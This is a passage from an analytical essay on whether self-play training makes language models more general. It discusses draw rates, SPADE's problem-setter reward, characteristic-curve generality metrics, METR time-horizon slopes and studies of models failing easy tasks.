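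During self-play on SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from between 7% and 13% of training games to between 25% and 31% across the four models. On GameSmith's larger set of games, the draw rate ended between 5% and 15%. Some increase is a sign of better play, since tic-tac-toe is a draw when neither side makes a mistake. The training games were between copies of the same model, so they don't show whether it also started to draw with weaker players.

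Of these three studies, only SCO-PAL includes a clearly weak opponent in its main results, and it compares scores before and after training. None of the three reports a separate score against a weak player at successive checkpoints, so a temporary decline could have gone unnoticed.

### When one copy sets the problems

In problem-setting self-play, one copy of a language model sets problems for another to solve, so the equivalent of a weak opponent is an easy problem. If the setter's only goal were to defeat the solver, it could set impossible problems and would learn nothing useful. Researchers therefore reward it for problems that the solver can sometimes solve.

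Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use one model for both roles. As the designer, it writes a small game or task as a computer program, together with a hint. As the solver, it attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The first part of the designer's reward is

average result with the hint − average result without it

If the solver succeeds 50% of the time without the hint and 90% with it, the difference is 0.40. For an easy task, the rates might be 98% and 99%, a difference of only 0.01. An impossible task also earns almost nothing, because the hint doesn't help. The second part of the reward is highest when the solver succeeds 40% to 60% of the time, and it falls off on either side of that range. This part has a weight of 0.6, and the first part has a weight of 0.4.

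As the solver improves, types of task that once earned the full reward become too easy, and the designer learns to write harder ones. SPADE also stores earlier tasks and gives the designer those with the largest hint effect as starting points, so tasks the solver has mastered tend to drop out.

Easy tasks that remain in training have little effect on the solver. The solver attempts each task 16 times, and SPADE compares each attempt with the average of the others, so if all 16 succeed, there is no difference to learn from. A solver with a 99% success rate on a task gets all 16 right about 85% of the time, while one with a 50% success rate almost never does.

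The method provides some protection against forgetting, but the protection is weakest against small declines. If the solver's success rate on a formerly easy type of task dropped to 60%, the designer would again get a high reward for writing such tasks, and they could return to training. A drop from 99% to 85% would bring much less reward, and the designer would still have to write such a task again.

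Easy tasks also do not disappear completely in practice. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' main experiment, the share of tasks that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to only about a third. The rest were easier or harder, so the solver may still have been given many easy ones.

### Accuracy on easy tasks

SPADE's main results show large gains on difficult tests. The largest model's average on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 58.3%. Four of the eight came from Reasoning-Gym, a program that generates puzzles at different levels of difficulty, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used only its hard setting. Those four tests therefore couldn't show whether the model had started to fail easy puzzles. Testing several checkpoints on the easy setting would be a simple way to find out.

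The same experiment also shows that training without self-play can make a model less accurate in one area while improving it in another, so self-play has to be compared with other kinds of training. Training the largest model on a fixed collection of tasks raised its Reasoning-Gym scores but lowered its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 61.5% to 56.9%. With SPADE, the AIME score rose to 62.8%.

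GameSmith reports GLM-4-9B's accuracy before and after it was trained to imitate the larger model's games. Its accuracy was already high on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, and fell from 98.9% to 94.9%. On a harder set of puzzles, about putting five objects in order, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 91.9%, and its average on all 13 benchmarks rose by almost 11 points.

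The model's own self-play didn't cause this decline on an easy task, because it had not yet begun. Games may not have caused it either, since a copy that imitated the larger model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems fell nearly as far, to 95.6%.

For the self-play stage, Li and colleagues report averages over groups of benchmarks, which could hide a similar fall on a single easy task. They measured these averages at seven points during the training of Qwen3-4B-Base. When they used SPIRAL's method of adjusting the results on GameSmith's games, the average on knowledge questions fell by more than five points by update 120 and then recovered. With GameSmith's own method, it moved by at most two and a half points. Li and colleagues attribute the larger fall to SPIRAL's running averages, which become unreliable when the model plays each of hundreds of game variants only a few times.

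## What the pattern says about whether a system is becoming more general

A system can gain against strong opponents, lose points to weak ones, and still raise its average score. Whether that makes it more general depends on what "general" means. It can mean that a system reliably does everything easier than the hardest things it can do, or that it does well in many different games or domains. A system can become more general in one sense while becoming less general in the other.

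### The characteristic curve

A characteristic curve plots a system's success rate against the difficulty of the task. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use it to separate how capable a system is from how general it is. Let ψ(h) be the average success rate, from 0 to 1, on tasks of difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve:

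Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

For generality, they first weight each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

The spread S and the generality Γ are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

If a system succeeds at everything up to difficulty c and fails at everything harder, then Ψ = c and M = c²/2, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. Any other curve with the same capability includes some failures on easier tasks and some successes on harder ones, which raises M and therefore the spread.

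The following two systems have the same average success rate, 50%, when the tasks are evenly spaced from 0 to 10.

| Difficulty | Steep system | Flat system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 0% | 20% |

Both systems have a capability of 5. The steep system has M = 13, a spread of √(26 − 25) = 1 and a generality of 1. The flat system has M = 17.8, a spread of √(35.6 − 25) ≈ 3.3 and a generality of about 0.3. It solves some tasks that the steep system never solves, but it fails one in five of the easiest tasks.

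For smooth curves like these, a steeper fall means greater generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't calculate generality from the slope, however, because real curves often go up and down. In one of their data sets, people and computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability because they solved some hard series of that kind. But they were less general than most of the people because they failed on simple series that followed other patterns.

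Generality has to be read together with capability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. Under the earlier formula it uses, both have infinite generality, but the first is more capable.

### Opponents as a scale of difficulty

In a game, one can treat each opponent as a task and the opponent's strength as the task's difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did this for two world computer chess championships, using each opponent's final score as the measure of strength. In 2005, the winner, Zappa, drew with the last-placed program, Fute. Zappa won all its other games, and Fute lost all of its others. When generality is measured this way, the draw made both programs less general, since Zappa failed to win at its easiest task and Fute half succeeded at its hardest.

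Adding a small amount of success δ at difficulty h changes S² by about 2δ(h − Ψ). The spread S therefore increases when a system does better against opponents above its capability Ψ, and also when it does worse against opponents below it. A system that improves against strong opponents while getting worse against weak ones becomes less general for both reasons.

The next table gives an invented example with six levels of opponent, each covering one unit of difficulty.

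| Checkpoint | Level 1 (weakest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Capability | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.78 | 1.03 |
| Later, with a decline | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.69 |
| Later, without a decline | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.48 | 0.85 |

The later checkpoint with a decline is more capable and less general than the earlier one, as expected. But the checkpoint in the last row is also less general, even though it does at least as well as the earlier one against every opponent. Its gains left it with partial success at more levels, which flattened its curve. So a system can become less general by this measure without getting worse against any opponent.

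Under the Elo formula, a higher rating moves the whole curve towards stronger opponents without changing its shape. If the scale starts with opponents who lose every game, the spread stays at about 315 Elo points however strong the player becomes. The flatter curve that Laskos fitted to Leela Chess Zero's results in 2018 has a spread of about 788 points. By this measure, Leela was much less general than an ordinary engine with the same rating, though Laskos's test didn't show whether it had become less general during training.

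Higher capability also doesn't usually come with lower generality when different players are compared. Hernández-Orallo (2019) had asked in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* whether the AI methods that perform best are also the most general. The 2021 study made 13 comparisons, covering people, animals and machines. In 12 of them, the correlation between capability and generality was between −0.17 and 0.92. Only one was clearly negative, at −0.32. These comparisons don't follow any one system through training, but they give no reason to expect a trade-off.

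### Whether a weaker opponent is an easier task

A generally weak opponent can be a hard task for one particular system, as the ring-capturing adversary was for KataGo.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) argues against using one scale of difficulty for every agent, because a specialist may be good at problems in one range of the scale and worse at both harder and easier ones. It concludes that a valid measure of difficulty must be specific to the agent.

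However, a difficulty scale specific to KataGo would make the test circular. Ranking opponents by how often they beat KataGo would make the ring-capturing adversary one of the hardest, and KataGo's curve would fall steadily by construction. Showing that a system fails at easy things requires a scale that doesn't depend on that system's own failures.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer measures of difficulty that come from the task itself, such as its size or the resources needed to solve it. Even then, the choice of measure can change the result. They compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two measures of how hard each flower was to classify. The more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure and very slightly more general under the other. The type of program that came out as most general also differed between the two.

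The average for each level can also hide a weakness against particular opponents. If the system always beats 49 of the 50 opponents at one level and always loses to the other, the curve still shows 0.98 at that level.

A flat curve may also come from random blunders rather than narrow skill. Suppose a system fails one in five easy tasks. It may have a 20% chance of failing each task on every attempt, or it may always fail the same fifth because they require a skill it lacks. The curve and the measured generality are the same in both cases, but repeating each task several times shows which is happening.

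METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, repeats its tasks in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, given tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were therefore partly systematic and partly random. A tester could do the same in a game by replaying the same opponents from the same openings and checking whether the same kinds of position keep causing losses.

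### Breadth across games and domains

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a system's expected performance over a range of tasks, which is much closer to breadth. Suppose a system scores 0.95 against beginners at chess and 0 at shogi and Go, which it hasn't learned. After more training, it scores 0.90 at all three. Its average has risen from 0.32 to 0.90, so it has become far more general in this sense, even though it does worse against beginners at chess.

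Real systems have gained breadth too. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite DeepMind's programs from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which learned several board games and many video games, as progress in both capability and generality. The growing number of games is clear evidence of breadth, but it doesn't show how reliably each program beat weak players. Self-play on a simple card game also improved a language model's average score on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but those scores don't show how well the model played against weak card players.

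Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide this. They point out that two systems may have the same mean although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also propose a measure based on the characteristic curve, but their formula for spread differs from the 2021 one:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks on which the system succeeds. For a system that succeeds on every task up to difficulty c and on none beyond it, this gives S² = c³/12. A system that is perfect up to difficulty 10 would then count as less general than one that is perfect up to difficulty 5. The 2021 formula gives both systems a spread of zero, so it is better suited to comparing a system with a stronger version of itself.

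### Easy tasks that language models fail

Studies of language models provide a parallel, but not evidence about self-play. The models they compare differ in size, data and training method, and none of the studies isolates the effect of training a model against a copy of itself.

The best-known example is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They compared several families of models and found that the models generally did better on tasks people considered easier. But even the larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, made some mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

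The researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner told Science Media Centre Spain that the larger models were better at difficult tasks but less reliable on simpler questions. He said they tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding a question. A refusal and a wrong answer both count as failures on a characteristic curve, so a model that replaces refusals with wrong answers can become less reliable for its users without lowering its success rate. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a decline than the paper's title suggests.

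Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Some later models still failed easy tasks. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured the "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors. GPT-5.2 had to give only the answer, without tools. It multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly but got 127 × 82 wrong. It also gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even or odd number of 1s.

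A single mistake can greatly change the zero-error horizon. If a model with a horizon of 100 starts getting one problem of size 10 wrong, its horizon falls to 9. This makes the measure useful for finding rare failures on easy problems but poor for estimating how common they are.

Sato also tested the Qwen2.5 family of open models, and one comparison resembles this pattern. The model with 3 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 1.5 billion on products up to 99 × 99 (79.3% versus 75.9%), but its zero-error horizon was lower (15 versus 20). Averaged over five wordings of the question, the horizon was 12.0 for the larger model and 15.2 for the smaller, though it varied by several points with the wording. The fall didn't continue in larger models, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, had a horizon of 42.

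The gap is much wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), a set of 85 visual tasks of 17 types, including counting the connected parts of a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved nine tasks, and Claude Fable 5, a strong model for reasoning and coding, solved three. GPT-5.5 failed all five tasks in 11 of the 17 types, which suggests missing skills rather than random errors. These tasks are easy for people, but human ability is only one possible scale of difficulty. The models may just be weak at vision, which would be a lack of breadth.

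### The slope of METR's time horizons

METR's tests give a characteristic curve with a slope that one can compare across models. The measure of difficulty is how long a task takes a human expert, and most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the fitted curve, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

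where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and H is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A smaller β means a flatter curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

H₈₀ = H × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon is therefore 4^(1/β), and a larger ratio means a flatter curve.

In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR announced that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its older set of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Its 80% horizon was only about 27 minutes. In a discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a participant listed the ratios for this and earlier models. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula.

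| Model, by release date | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Increase in the odds of failure when task length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.5 | × 1.8 |
| o3 | 4.4 | × 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | 7.1 | × 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2 | × 1.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.4 | × 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.6 | × 1.5 |

The ratios show no steady trend before Claude Opus 4.5. The post's author fitted a line to a larger set of models and found that the curves were getting flatter, but across all companies this trend was statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was included.

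The ratio also depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same model a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on a larger set of tasks. In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reply on METR's behalf gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what appears to be this model, which would make the ratio 7.6 instead of 10.6. After METR corrected an error in its method, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of roughly 10.

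Occasional failures on very short tasks explain much of this flatness. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, the best-known measure, fell from 12 hours to nine. It fell even though the change only improved the model's results, because the fitted curve no longer had to be flat enough to account for failures on short tasks.

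It is doubtful that the slopes differ much between models. METR's predictions for tasks left out of the fitting were most accurate when it gave every model the same slope. The newest models are even harder to compare, because METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Task length has the same weakness as opponent strength, since tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. A statistician who works with METR got considerably longer 80% horizons from a similar analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But mixing hard and easy tasks of the same length flattens the average curve of success against length, even if the model's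 success falls steeply with real difficulty. Mixing opponents of different styles at the same rating could have the same effect.

### Publishing the whole curve

Developers should publish a system's whole characteristic curve at each checkpoint, not just the mean, to show whether the system is becoming more general. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared models on other organisations' benchmarks, but most of the published results were single percentages, which aren't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. METR had to assume the average slope from its own tasks, so those results couldn't have revealed a model with an unusually flat curve.

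Publishing characteristic curves is practical even for many models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) includes them for all the language models tested.

The scale has to stay the same across a self-play system's checkpoints, so testers should fix the opponents' ratings in advance, using games that don't involve the system. The scale should start with opponents so weak that the system ought to win every game. Testers should publish the full matrix of results alongside the curve, and a separate curve for each game to show breadth.
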